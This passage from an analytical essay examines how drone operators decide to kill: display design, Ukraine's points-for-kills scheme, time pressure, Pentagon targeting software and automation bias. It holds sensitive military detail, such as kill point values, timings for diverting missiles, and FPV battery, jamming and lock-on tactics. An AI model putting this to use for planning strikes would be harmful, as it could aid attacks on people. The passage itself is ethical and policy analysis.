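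We can learn only a little about weapons from this. Operators don't usually profit from a death as players do in the Dictator Game. The Charity Game is a closer match, because operators also weigh a person's interests against a cause they believe in. But blurring had no consistent effect in that game. The researchers suggest that live interaction made the partner seem more present in the video version. A drone feed shows moving images, as a video call does, but the person on screen can't interact with the operator, so it is unclear which result applies.

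Blurring a face also hid no useful information from the players, who knew exactly what their money would do. On a weapon's display, the same blur could hide a child or raised hands. A poor picture may therefore endanger people more by hiding facts than by weakening the operator's sympathy.

### What should the screen show?

Sparrow wanted an interface that makes killing easier when it is justified and harder when it is not. He accepted that designers cannot judge each shot in advance or stop an operator who is determined to commit a crime. He therefore asked them to design for the situations in which people would normally use the weapon. His main demands were:

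- The display should tell the operator about a target's identity, intentions and history as well as location and current activity, drawing on informants and other sources besides the robot's camera.
- It should let the operator understand what happens to people when the weapon hits them.
- The robot should offer alternatives to killing, such as speaking to people nearby or using a less lethal weapon.
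- The system should record its data so that investigators can find out who was responsible, and the people responsible should feel so at the time.

Sparrow wanted operators to have as much morally relevant information as possible. But speakers at the National Research Council's workshop warned that operators make errors when they concentrate too long on one task or when something striking but irrelevant distracts them. Designers therefore have to choose which information to show, and they need to know which information improves decisions.

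Asaro put this question to engineers in *Modeling the moral user* (2009) and explained his approach in an interview, *Military Robots and Just War Theory* (2010). Cummings had proposed that engineers agree on values, such as limiting civilian deaths, and compare designs against them. Others wanted software that would block unlawful shots. Asaro objected that both approaches treat ethics as something engineers can settle beforehand, whereas people deliberate about the situation in front of them. He asked whether a gun that won't fire at innocent people makes him more ethical or "just less likely to shoot them".

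Either would benefit the people in front of the gun, but Asaro's point matters more in situations the engineers did not foresee, where only the operator's judgement can help. He therefore wanted researchers to study what information people use when they decide to kill, and what part emotion, empathy and stress play. Designers could then build displays around the findings. If operators have too much information, the system should filter it. If they don't know how far to trust it, the system should show when and how it was obtained and how reliable it is. In Kabul, for example, a note beside the car might have read: "White Corolla, common model. Link to ISIS-K inferred from one stop at a suspect compound."

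However, studying how operators decide does not show how they should decide. The Uruzgan crew relied on the passengers' clothing and even on the absence of visible rifles. A display that delivered those cues faster would have suited the crew's habits but made its judgement worse. Designers need a separate standard of success, such as whether crews stop when a child appears. Simulated strikes that compare crews by this standard could also compare displays. Asaro admitted that researchers did not yet understand these decisions well, so his proposal is a research programme rather than a finished design.

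### Zoom, goggles and sound

Designers can show operators a close view and a wide view at the same time. But it is hard to look away from a close-up of a man's hands, so the display would need to alert operators when someone new enters the wide view.

Goggles fill an FPV pilot's view, which should help with steering, but they also block the pilot's view of people nearby. On a shared monitor, a colleague can point to a figure in the corner. The British crew in Afghanistan called off its strike because the sensor operator noticed something the pilot had missed. An FPV navigator may be able to see the pilot's video but has to describe any problem aloud while the pilot flies. Sparrow also expected immersive displays to increase stress. This evidence comes from how the equipment works and from one incident, not from comparing pilots with and without goggles.

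Operators usually hear their own troops but not the people on the screen. Sparrow quotes a drone operator who described powerful anger when American troops came under fire. He suspected that remote systems convey anger more readily than compassion or respect, and not hearing the people on the screen may be one reason. Serhii, the former Ukrainian pilot, said that not hearing screams made killing easier, but he was comparing drones with the infantry, which differs in many other ways.

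Besides stirring the operator's feelings, a microphone and loudspeaker on a ground robot would let the operator hear children inside a building, or tell a man to put down his rifle and see whether he does. Engineers at the 2004 workshop wanted displays that used sound and touch to spread the operator's workload across several senses.

### Controllers and triggers

Sparrow cites reports that designers modelled control units on PlayStation and Game Boy controllers because potential operators already knew how to use them. Militaries still draw both equipment and recruits from gaming. *Mapping Russia's call to Xbox warriors to wage its Ukraine drone offensive* (Harding, 2026) reported that Moscow was recruiting a 165,000-strong force to use console skills in drone warfare. *From Halo to Hormuz* (Eastman, 2026) describes Xbox controllers used against enemy drones, which carry no people whom operators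 could dehumanise.

A familiar controller should improve control, since a pilot who doesn't have to think about the buttons can pay more attention to the picture. The claim that it weakens awareness rests mostly on remarks. The best known is that the work is "like a video game", which Sparrow attributes to an analyst and Royakkers and van Est attribute to a young pilot. Sparrow also quotes Major Sam Morgan, who trained Predator pilots and said that trainers had to impress on them that they were killing people. This is better evidence because Morgan knew the crews, but we can't tell from it how much of the effect came from the controls and how much from the screen or the safe office.

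A more specific worry from the 2004 workshop is that when several machines share a standard interface, operators may not form a separate mental model of each, and may make errors as a result. Pilots might make similar errors with a gamepad they have used for years to kill video game characters who come back to life, but this is speculative. Researchers could test it by having pilots carry out the same simulated strikes with a gamepad and with a different controller.

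The number of steps needed to fire probably matters less than what happens if the operator does nothing. A Reaper crew that hesitates before launch does not fire, but if it hesitates once the missile is in the air, the missile kills the target. Similarly, an FPV drone in its final dive will hit unless the pilot turns it away.

Extra confirmations can create a pause before launch, but crews may answer "yes" out of habit if the answer is nearly always yes. Questions that require the crew to look at the picture, such as how many people are inside the blast area, are more likely to help. Sparrow adds that the worst system for operators' mental health is one that leaves them believing they could have changed an outcome when they could not. A display should therefore make clear when the last chance to divert a missile has passed.

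### Points for kills

Ukraine awards military units points for strikes through its Army of Drones Bonus scheme, also called ePoints. The scheme began in 2024, according to NDTV's *Ukraine's "Call Of Duty" Style War System Rewards Troops For Russian Kills*. A unit submits video of a strike, officials check it, and the unit can then spend its points on drones, ground robots and jamming equipment in an online shop called Brave1 Market. A leaderboard ranks the units. About 95% of drone units had joined by spring, The Kyiv Independent (2026) reported.

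The current point values are secret, but Cleave (2026) published a list in The Telegraph in January. According to Ukrinform's *Нацгвардія накопичила на Brave1 Market понад 1,7 мільйона балів за бойові результати* (2026), Ukraine's National Guard had collected 1.7 million points, equivalent to $195 million, or roughly $115 a point.

| Result | Points | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| Wounding a soldier | 8 | $900 |
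| Killing a soldier | 12 | $1,400 |
| Killing a drone operator | 25 | $2,900 |
| Destroying a tank | 40 | $4,600 |
| Destroying a multiple rocket launcher | 50 | $5,700 |
| Capturing a soldier with a drone | 120 | $13,800 |

During 2026, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence extended the scheme to snipers, army aviation and mobile air-defence teams, and added a multiplier for innovative uses of drones (*Updated e-Points system*). On 4 December the ministry announced that shooting down a jet-powered attack drone would earn five times as many points as shooting down one with a piston engine (Костенко, 2026, *За збиття реактивних "Шахедів" військовим нараховуватимуть єБали*). *Міноборони підтвердило затримки з оплатами виробникам за програмою «єБали»* (h.ua, 2026) reports that by September units had used the scheme to order more than 750,000 items worth 51.9 billion hryvnias (roughly $1.2 billion),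 that the ministry was late in paying manufacturers, and that it planned further changes to the points.

Defenders see the scheme mainly as a way to distribute scarce weapons. Units that get results receive more equipment and can choose what they need, instead of waiting for whatever headquarters sends. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet, describes a little-known brigade whose drone teams no longer have to raise money from the public. Units earn points not only for killing but also for reconnaissance, supply runs and evacuations by robot.

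Critics dislike how scoring changes the meaning of a death. Richard Knighton, the head of Britain's armed forces, saw the scoring system on a visit to Ukraine and found this "gamification" of killing distasteful, even eerie. *Геймификация убийств* (Шафирко, 2026) reports his remarks for Vesti, a Russian state outlet that has an interest in spreading them. Critics can also cite supporters of the system. The Independent quotes Mykhailo Fedorov, then a deputy prime minister, as saying that there was "little to no emotional reflection" and that it felt like technical work.

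The points go to the unit, so pilots aren't paid for kills. But pilots still have a stake in the score, because the drones their unit gets for its points help it survive and keep fighting. This makes the decision a little more like the Dictator Game, in which players gained at their partner's expense and blurring had its clearest effect.

Some of the incentives are troubling in themselves. Under the January values, killing a soldier whom a drone has already wounded could raise the score for him from 8 points to 12. The law protects soldiers who are too badly hurt to fight, so this can be a small incentive to commit a crime. The reward for a capture is ten times the reward for a kill, which encourages units to take prisoners instead. A unit with a better than one-in-ten chance of capturing a soldier would expect more points from trying than from certainly killing him. But an FPV pilot would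 find it hard to guard a prisoner, because the drone cannot hover or linger.

There is some evidence that scoring affects which targets units hunt. In 2025 Ukraine raised the reward for killing infantry from 6 points to 12. The Independent reported that participating units killed or wounded 18,000 Russian soldiers that September, and Cleave put the figure for December at 33,000. In April 2026 Ukrainian drones killed or incapacitated more than 35,200, according to The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game, with points and prizes* (2026). The Post attributes the toll partly to the decision to target soldiers, but also to Russia's massed attacks, and notes that losses tend to rise in autumn and winter, when soldiers have less cover. Andrii Hrytseniuk, who runs the agency behind the scheme, said the points were changed after Russia pulled back its vehicles and began sending small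 groups of infantry instead.

None of this shows that pilots kill people they would otherwise have spared. To find out, researchers would have to compare how often pilots held fire or accepted a surrender before and after the reward doubled. The scheme's archive contains some of the records that Sparrow wanted, since each claim needs at least two videos. But it would be a poor source for this comparison, because a pilot who turns away from a doubtful target would not submit a claim.

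The Post describes one such pair of videos from April. In the first, a Russian soldier sees the drone when it has almost reached him, throws up his hands in panic and starts to run. In the second, a surveillance drone zooms in on his apparently lifeless face. The close-up makes the death very vivid, but it also serves as proof for a claim, and a viewer may look at it mainly to see whether the kill will count.

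### One strike on two screens

Suppose a Reaper crew has permission to attack a man in a walled yard. The missile takes 30 seconds to arrive, and signals take one second each way. For the missile to land on empty ground, the laser must start moving at least six seconds before impact, so no later than 24 seconds after launch. Fifteen seconds after launch, a child comes out of the house.

The first version of the screen shows a map with a red marker for the man and a circle for the blast area. The software takes five seconds to recognise a new person and add a marker. Before launch, it prompts the crew to confirm the attack.

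The second version shows live video, with a close-up beside a wide view of the yard. It immediately outlines anything that moves inside the blast area, without identifying it. A note beside the man shows who identified him, when, and what is still in doubt. The crew has to enter the number of people inside the circle before launch, and a bar then shows how long they have left to divert the missile.

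The video image of the child reaches the crew's equipment 16 seconds after launch, and the child's marker appears on the map at 21 seconds. The crew's command must arrive by 24 seconds and takes one second to transmit. If the crew takes three seconds to react, a command based on the video arrives at 20 seconds, in time, while one based on the map arrives at 25, one second too late.

| | Map with markers | Video with evidence |
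|---|---|---|
| What the crew can know | Where the man is, and that somebody has called him hostile | Why somebody identified him as a target, what is in doubt, and who else is visible |
| What the crew may feel | Little at the time, and perhaps less distress later | More concern for the child, and more distress if the child dies |
| What the crew can stop | The launch, but not the missile after the child appears | The launch, and the missile for four more seconds after its command arrives |

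The figures are invented, except for the flight time and the delay, which match those of some real strikes. The video will also outline dogs and goats, and a crew that diverts a missile because of a goat may let a dangerous man escape. Faster software would also help the crew with the map. If the marker appeared after three seconds instead of five, the command would arrive with one second to spare, but the crew would still not know who had called the man hostile, or why.

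## Do operators have time to deliberate?

Royakkers and van Est forecast that armed forces would demand ever faster decisions, and that operators would have to act on a tidy picture they had no time to check. Three periods matter here. *Watching time* is how long anyone can observe the target before someone proposes a strike. *Decision time* runs from that proposal until the weapon is on its way. *Abort time* is how long after that the operator can still divert the weapon.

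### Three clocks

| | Remotely piloted aircraft | FPV drone |
|---|---|---|
| Watching time | Hours, or weeks if aircraft take turns | Whatever reconnaissance drones have had; hours if a fibre-optic drone lies in wait |
| Decision time | A few minutes to several hours for approval | Minutes: about 15 from request to impact at best, including the flight |
| Abort time | Roughly 30 seconds of missile flight, not all of it usable | The whole flight on paper, but only seconds with the target in view |

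A Reaper crew can't use all of a missile's flight time to decide whether to abort. In the example of the walled yard, signal delay, reaction time and the need to move the laser early took up 11 seconds of the missile's 30-second flight. The crew could therefore save a child only if the child appeared in the first 19 seconds.

An FPV pilot can turn away at any point, but has little reason to until the target comes into view. If the drone flies at 60 kilometres an hour and the pilot can make out a person from 200 metres, it hits 12 seconds later. If hills or buildings block the radio signal for the last 50 metres, the pilot sees nothing for the final three seconds. That leaves nine seconds to work out who the person is, decide whether to attack and, if not, steer away.

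Limited battery life adds to the pressure. A loaded FPV drone can typically fly for about 10 to 20 minutes. With a 15-minute battery, a drone that has flown ten kilometres at 60 km/h has five minutes left and needs ten to get home. A pilot who has doubts about a target can look for another, but will lose the drone if they decide not to strike at all. At five kilometres, the same drone could search for five minutes and still return, although landing with a live warhead is dangerous.

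Watching for a long time doesn't make up for a short decision time if the scene changes at the end. In Kabul, the strike cell had eight hours to study Zemari Ahmadi's car, but only about two minutes to find out who else was in the courtyard where it stopped. More time doesn't guarantee restraint either, since the Russian pilot who attacked a young civilian reportedly had 15 seconds to look at him.

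Physics limits how long operators have to abort a strike. They often have limited time to decide on one because the target is driving away or shooting at troops, but commanders can also shorten that time by asking for more strikes than their staff can examine.

### Why armed forces want speed

A missile launcher that fires and drives off at 40 kilometres an hour is nearly seven kilometres away ten minutes later, so slow approval can make a strike impossible. Speed also protects a military's own people, for example by warning a pilot sooner about an enemy missile. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by the U.S. Air Force officer Patricia Brennan, reports a general's claim that AI had cut the time needed to get intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds.

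American plans also treat speed as an advantage over the enemy. According to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026), a 2023 Pentagon strategy sought "fast, precise and resilient kill chains". A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to hitting it. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads U.S. Central Command, said in a video reported by DefenseScoop that AI could do in seconds work that once took hours or days. He added that humans would always make the final decision about what to shoot.

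Faster software could give people more time to think. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded the Pentagon's Project Maven, said analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and only 3% analysing it. Suppose that a case took 100 minutes and that software cuts the gathering from 97 minutes to seven. An analyst could then spend 93 minutes on analysis and finish no later than before, or spend the same three minutes on analysis and get through ten times as many targets. Commanders in effect choose between these options when they decide how many targets they want.

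### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the Pentagon, puts drone video, satellite images, radar and other intelligence on a single map. Image-recognition software draws a yellow box around a possible target. The user can select the target, compare the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result. A Pentagon official quoted by CSIS said this used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving information between them by hand.

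The best-known claim about Maven, from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), is that the U.S. Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Many consider the Iraq cell the most efficient in American history. The head of the U.S. geospatial intelligence agency later said that the smaller team could "match and even exceed" the older one (Breaking Defense, 2025).

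The corps achieved this in exercises, some of which ended with live fire at practice targets. The exercises are good evidence that a small team can move a target quickly from detection to attack, but much weaker evidence about whether 20 people can tell a civilian from a fighter. Retellings can also change the comparison. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, describe a hundredfold cut in the time needed for targeting, whereas Probasco compared numbers of staff.

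Probasco reports that army leaders hope to make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, counting decisions to dismiss a target as well as decisions to attack. If 20 people shared these equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. If every decision took ten minutes, the army would need 167 people.

The United States used Maven in the war it and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. The Washington Institute puts the total at more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. These figures average one target every 86 seconds on the first day and about one every four minutes over the 38 days.

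These averages don't show how long anyone spent on a target, because many teams work at once and planners can prepare a list of fixed targets long before a war. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor (*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026) that the time operators had to review targets was "exceedingly small". CSIS thinks Maven can speed up decisions without making them less rigorous. Neither gives measured review times, which would best settle the question.

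### Two minutes per target

Operators who carry out a strike often have to trust someone else's review of the target, so it matters how much time the reviewers had. Suppose software proposes 60 targets an hour and two people review them. The reviewers then have two minutes per target. If a proper check takes ten minutes, they can properly check only 12 of the 60, and the other 48 must wait or go ahead without one. Properly checking all 60 each hour would take ten reviewers.

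Software could help by gathering the latest images for reviewers. If this cut a proper check to four minutes, two reviewers could check 30 targets an hour. But if the software also doubled the number of proposals to 120 an hour, they would still be checking only a quarter of them.

Suppose also that six of the 60 proposals are mistakes. If the two reviewers check 12 proposals at random, they will find about one of the six. Real error rates may be higher. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. According to CSIS, the system has improved dramatically since then. However, a reviewer who has two minutes may still miss an error that they would catch in ten.

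Reviewers can do better than chance by starting with targets that show warning signs, such as old intelligence or a school nearby. Both signs were present in the strike on a girls' school in the city of Minab, which killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, on the first day of the Iran war. The Pentagon hasn't released its findings, but O'Connor says U.S. officials have confirmed American involvement to several news outlets.

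Accounts differ on what the reviewers could have known. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target if they did not compare old and new images. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), citing CNN, reports that three sources said the targeting platform contained repeated warnings to re-verify the old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency".

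If those sources are right, the software gave people a reason to stop and they didn't take the time to act on it. The target was a building and couldn't move, so it gave nobody a reason to hurry. Commanders may have wanted to hit as much as possible before Iran could respond, but that was a choice about the pace of the campaign. Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*.

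Early reports about Gaza claimed that Israeli officers had only seconds to check each target suggested by Lavender, a system that searches a database of suspected fighters. Kahn and colleagues write that this was "likely incorrect", citing a later article from 2024. They say Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders were prepared to accept. If so, before any officer looked at a name, someone had already made a crucial decision about how much doubt was acceptable. Giving officers longer to check would help only a little if the standard for approving a target was low.

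Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a congressional hearing in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She argued, as Oliverio reports, that the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the system's recommendation. The two reviewers in the example lack time, but the Minab reviewers may have had a warning and a way to act on it.

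### The USS Vincennes

Time pressure can make people rely on a machine too much or too little. Different writers have used the USS Vincennes, the warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, as an example of each. Like remote operators, its crew knew the target only through instruments, though they were not operating a drone. The crew fired about seven minutes after the airliner took off.

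Royakkers and van Est use the case to warn that automated systems may push commanders to decide before they are ready. Kahn and colleagues use it to illustrate "algorithm aversion", the rejection of a machine's output in favour of one's own judgement, even when the machine is more reliable. They write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

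Both readings may be partly right. The ship's system held accurate altitude data, but its display was hard to use correctly in a hurry. More time might have kept the crew from thinking that the airliner was descending, and so might an arrow on the display showing that it was climbing.

The two interpretations suggest opposite remedies. Ordering a crew to be more sceptical of the machine would help if the machine was rushing them into a mistake, but would make things worse if they were already ignoring a correct reading. Crews need a quick way to check a doubtful reading, and practice in using it.

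### Can a fast decision be deliberate?

A decision process can be quick and still respond to reasons, as guidance control requires. A driver who brakes for a child doesn't weigh the arguments first, but would not have braked for a plastic bag. A skilled sensor operator who sees a child and immediately moves the laser is responding to a reason in the same way. Years of practice have shortened the operator's reasoning, but the operator is no less responsible for the result.

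People can also do the reasoning in advance. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 fighter pilots, whom the U.S. Navy instructs to keep their hands off the control stick while a catapult launches them from a carrier. The flight computer sets the correct take-off angle, and a pilot who changes it makes a crash more likely. The pilot monitors the launch closely and remains responsible, but engineers and the Navy decided long beforehand that the computer should steer.

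A Reaper crew can similarly plan an abort. Before launch, the crew picks a patch of empty ground and agrees to move the laser there if anyone new enters the blast area. If a child then appears, the sensor operator only has to recognise that someone has entered the area. An FPV team could agree before take-off that the pilot will turn away from anyone with raised hands and crash the drone in a particular field. The team would then have accepted losing the drone before the battery began to run out.

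However, planning works only for situations that somebody foresaw, and strikes vary more than catapult launches do, in ways that matter morally. Suppose a child runs into the yard just as a shepherd walks onto the empty ground where the crew had planned to divert the missile. The crew has perhaps ten seconds to find another place or choose between the two people. If it follows the plan, it will kill the shepherd, whom it never considered when it deliberated.

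Mistakes made in planning can also carry over into the strike. If everyone agreed before the flight that men carrying jugs must be moving explosives, a crew could act on that assumption quickly and consistently and still kill an aid worker.

Advance deliberation therefore justifies a decision to stop better than a decision to fire. A crew that aborts by mistake can often try again, but it can't undo a killing. When something happens that the plan did not cover, and no troops are in immediate danger, the safest rule is usually not to launch, or to divert a weapon already in flight if there is somewhere safe to send it. The decision is harder when waiting may also lead to deaths, as when a crew is supporting soldiers under fire.

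### What experiments show about haste

In *Trolley dilemma in the sky*, Christen, Narvaez and colleagues (2021) simulated a situation much like the one with the shepherd. They put 172 students and 75 U.S. Air Force cadets in the role of drone pilots and randomly assigned them to a military, firefighting or surveillance mission. In the military version, a missile was already flying towards five suspected terrorists when the pilot learned that they were friendly soldiers. The pilot had ten seconds to redirect it, which would kill one other person instead.

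The single victim was a peer in the first dilemma, a commander in the second and a family member in the third. Participants became less willing to redirect the missile as the victim's importance to them increased, especially in the military version. So ten seconds were enough for the victim's identity to influence the decision, although caring more about a relative is not obviously a good reason to let five soldiers die. All participants, including the firefighters, saw the dilemmas in the same order, so practice may explain part of the change, but the pattern was much weaker among the firefighters.

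Everyone in that experiment had at most ten seconds, so it can't show the effect of time pressure. *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues, 2016) tested this directly as part of a study of 1,413 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States. Participants judged whether it was right to sacrifice one person to save five, either under time pressure or after a delay. Time pressure had no effect on their judgements. Several smaller studies had found that haste made people less willing to sacrifice the one, but this study's much larger sample makes its result more convincing.

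Participants in such experiments receive all the facts in writing, so time pressure reduces only the time they have to weigh them. An operator must also find the facts in an image. Experiments in which people decide whether to shoot someone on a screen are closer to the operator's task, and time pressure harms decisions more in those experiments.

*How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot* describes a task in which participants see a person holding a gun or a harmless object such as a phone, and press "Shoot" or "Don't Shoot". With 630 milliseconds to respond, they are more likely to shoot unarmed Black people than unarmed white people. With 850 milliseconds, they tend instead to take longer to decide not to shoot unarmed Black people than unarmed white people. The extra fifth of a second gives people time to stop the bias from causing a wrongful shooting, though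 it doesn't remove the bias. Even an FPV pilot usually has more time than these participants, but also has to fly the drone and may have a much worse picture.

Unclear images may affect decisions to shoot more than stress does. *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty* reports that military personnel under threat of an electric shock responded sooner and with less confidence, but told friend from foe just as well. When the images were unclear, they became worse at telling the two apart and more inclined to shoot, so they hit more enemies but also more friends.

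These findings only partly support the idea that training can replace time. *A Reasonable Officer* describes a realistic police scenario in which 34 participants (27.9%) made at least one error with lethal force. Twenty-five shot a bystander who had suddenly pointed a phone at them, and 14 shot a man who was threatening to harm himself with a knife; five of them shot both. Each additional level of training was associated with 37% higher odds of shooting the man with the knife, which would raise a 10% chance of making this mistake to about 13%. Training was not randomly assigned, so other differences between the officers may explain this result. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a trained reaction is a good one.

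The content of the training probably matters most. In *Shoot or Don't Shoot?*, police cadets made better decisions in live-fire scenarios after learning where to direct their gaze and attention. Drone crews could practise a similar skill, such as checking the edges of the picture before looking back at the target.

Police officers also have a reason to hurry that remote operators usually lack. *Shoot or Don't Shoot?* cites an experiment in which suspects took 360 milliseconds on average to raise a gun and fire, while officers who were already aiming took 380 to shoot back. An officer who waits to see whether a suspect is holding a gun or a phone may die. A Reaper pilot in Nevada can wait another second without risking their own life, though the delay may endanger someone else if the man on the screen is pointing a gun at them.

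## Who is in control when software advises or steers?

Software can save an operator time by finding targets, recommending one of them or flying the last stretch of an attack. But each task it takes over removes a chance for the operator to notice a mistake. An operator who approves every strike may therefore make most of the decisions or almost none, depending on how many the software has already made.

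### How the operator's role shrinks

The smallest change software makes is to label what the operator sees. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues explain in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* that software such as Athena AI, a commercial system, draws a box around an object on the screen and, if the object is in its library, adds a category such as "vehicle". Other systems use algorithms to recommend what to do. Kahn and colleagues name three that Ukraine uses, Delta, GisArta and Kropyva, which combine data from battlefield sensors. Software can also remove options that it classes as unsafe, although the best evidence for this comes from a laboratory study of delivery drones.

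Software is taking over some of the steering too. Ukraine's 429th Achilles brigade and the company TENCORE tested AI navigation for ground robots in combat, according to Militarnyi. With navigation software, the operator still does the shooting and may watch the surroundings more carefully when not driving. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reported in October that Russia had begun using Koshchei, a fast reconnaissance drone that has AI capabilities and avoids obstacles.

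Drones with autonomous guidance struck Kyiv on 2 December, and Kryzhanivska writes that some Russian weapons can find, select and strike targets without an operator. After the launch of such a weapon, there is no operator's decision to assess. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027, according to Kakissis (2026) in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*.

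| What the software does | What the operator can still decide | What may be out of the operator's hands |
|---|---|---|
| Labels objects | Whether a label is right, and whether to attack | Which objects stand out on the screen |
| Recommends a target | Whether to accept the recommendation | Which possible targets the software passed over |
| Removes options | Which remaining option to take, or whether to do nothing | Whether to use an option that the software removed |
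| Navigates | Where to go, what to attack and when | The exact route |
| Guides the final approach | Which target to lock on to, and whether to cancel while the link holds | Everything after the link fails |
| Lets one person run many drones | All of the above, for the drone that the operator is watching | What the other drones do meanwhile, if they can act without approval |

### The last few hundred metres

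FPV pilots often lose a drone to jamming, or lose the video just before impact. With automatic final guidance, the pilot marks a target on the video, and software keeps the drone pointed at it even if the link fails. Both armies use AI-powered drones, and Kakissis shows a Ukrainian operator with one made by a company called The Fourth Law.

Whether this leaves the pilot with less control depends on when the pilot locks on. In the earlier example, the drone flies at 60 kilometres an hour, and its pilot can make out a person from 200 metres and loses the link at 50 metres. A pilot who waits until 200 metres to lock on still has nine seconds to cancel, and can spend all of them looking at the person because the software is steering.

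But a pilot who fears jamming has a reason to lock on earlier. Suppose the pilot locks on to a dark shape at 500 metres and jamming cuts the link at 300. A drone flown by hand would probably crash or miss. The guided drone flies on for 18 seconds and hits a person whom the pilot never saw clearly. Jamming used to accidentally protect some people whom pilots had misidentified, and automatic guidance removes that protection. An army could restore some of it by forbidding pilots to lock on until they have identified the target, but it would lose more drones.

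### One operator, many drones

If software can fly a drone, one person can supervise several. This can work well when decisions are rare, but even an operator who usually has plenty of spare time may face two decisions at once.

Suppose each drone needs a 30-second decision every five minutes, and the drones' schedules are unrelated. Five drones would take up only half the operator's time, but their decisions would probably overlap. For *n* drones, the chance that no two decisions overlap is (1 − *n*/10) raised to the power *n* − 1. The chance of an overlap is therefore 20% with two drones, 51% with three and 94% with five. When decisions overlap, the operator has to hurry, make one drone wait or let the software decide. Staggering the drones would avoid the overlap, but a commander who wants to overwhelm an enemy's defences wants them to arrive together.

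Operators also have to judge how far to trust each machine. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* describes research on a "pull-down effect", in which one unreliable drone lowers people's trust in the reliable ones. Making the drones more distinct did not clearly help pilots keep trusting the reliable ones. The sample was small, and one researcher suspected that the scenario had given pilots too little reason to tell the drones apart.

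In the "loyal wingman" arrangement, the pilot of a crewed aircraft supervises AI-enabled drones that fly close by. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* points out that this avoids the satellite delay, giving the pilot more time to step in and spare civilians. If that delay is one second each way, the pilot would gain two seconds. This helps if the pilot is already watching the right drone, but having to handle another decision at the same time could delay the pilot by 30 seconds.

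### Automation bias and the moral buffer

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. It leads people to follow bad advice (errors of commission) and to fail to act because the machine raised no alarm (errors of omission). For example, an operator might fire at a farmer because the software labelled him a fighter, or overlook a child because the software drew no box around her.

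Following a machine's advice can be reasonable rather than biased. Suppose an operator working alone identifies 72% of targets correctly, the software identifies 90% correctly, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is right. Only the software is right in 25.2% of all cases (0.90 × 0.28), and only the operator is right in 7.2% (0.10 × 0.72). The software is therefore right in 78% of their disagreements, so an operator with no other evidence should usually follow it. If the software guesses at random, it is right in only 28% of disagreements, and the operator should usually keep their own answer. The better choice depends on whether the software is more accurate than the operator, so operators need to know how accurate it is in the conditions they are working in.

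Accurate software can make the occasional error harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more errors of this kind when automation was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. An operator who has seen 200 correct recommendations has good reason to trust the next one, but has had no practice in spotting a mistake.

Mary Cummings, whose 2006 paper discussed the Vincennes, also warned that a computer can act as a "moral buffer" that lets people distance themselves from their actions. Dobos and colleagues describe this as a way people avoid guilt, often without realising it. After a terrible mistake, an operator who followed a recommendation can share the burden with the machine and whoever authorised its use, while one who decided alone may have to carry all of it.

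These two problems need different remedies. Someone with automation bias has misjudged how reliable the machine is, so publishing accurate error rates should help. Someone using the machine as a buffer may know that it is unreliable and follow it anyway because it offers an excuse. Error rates would do little for that person, who would need to know that "the computer recommended it" will not count as a defence.

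### Arkin's ethical governor

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed using software to restrain attacks instead of recommending them. His "ethical governor", developed in the late 2000s, would check a proposed attack against rules drawn from the law of war and the rules of engagement, and block the attack if it broke any of them. It would also estimate the harm to civilians, look for a weapon or firing position that reduced it, and block the attack if the harm was still excessive. Arkin designed the governor for autonomous robots, but engineers could put the same check between an operator's trigger and the weapon.

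The best argument for a governor is that it can only prevent an attack, never start one. If it works, it saves someone who would otherwise have died, and to that person it does not matter whether the operator became more ethical. Asaro objects that a gun with a governor makes its owner less dangerous without improving their judgement. This is correct, but it does not show that anyone should prefer a gun without one.

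A more practical objection is that the governor needs facts as well as rules. It can block fire into a marked cemetery, but to protect a farmer it must correctly identify him as one. If it relies on the same blurred video as the operator, it may make the same mistake. A governor can also block a lawful shot that would have saved soldiers under fire, so an army would probably want some way to override it.

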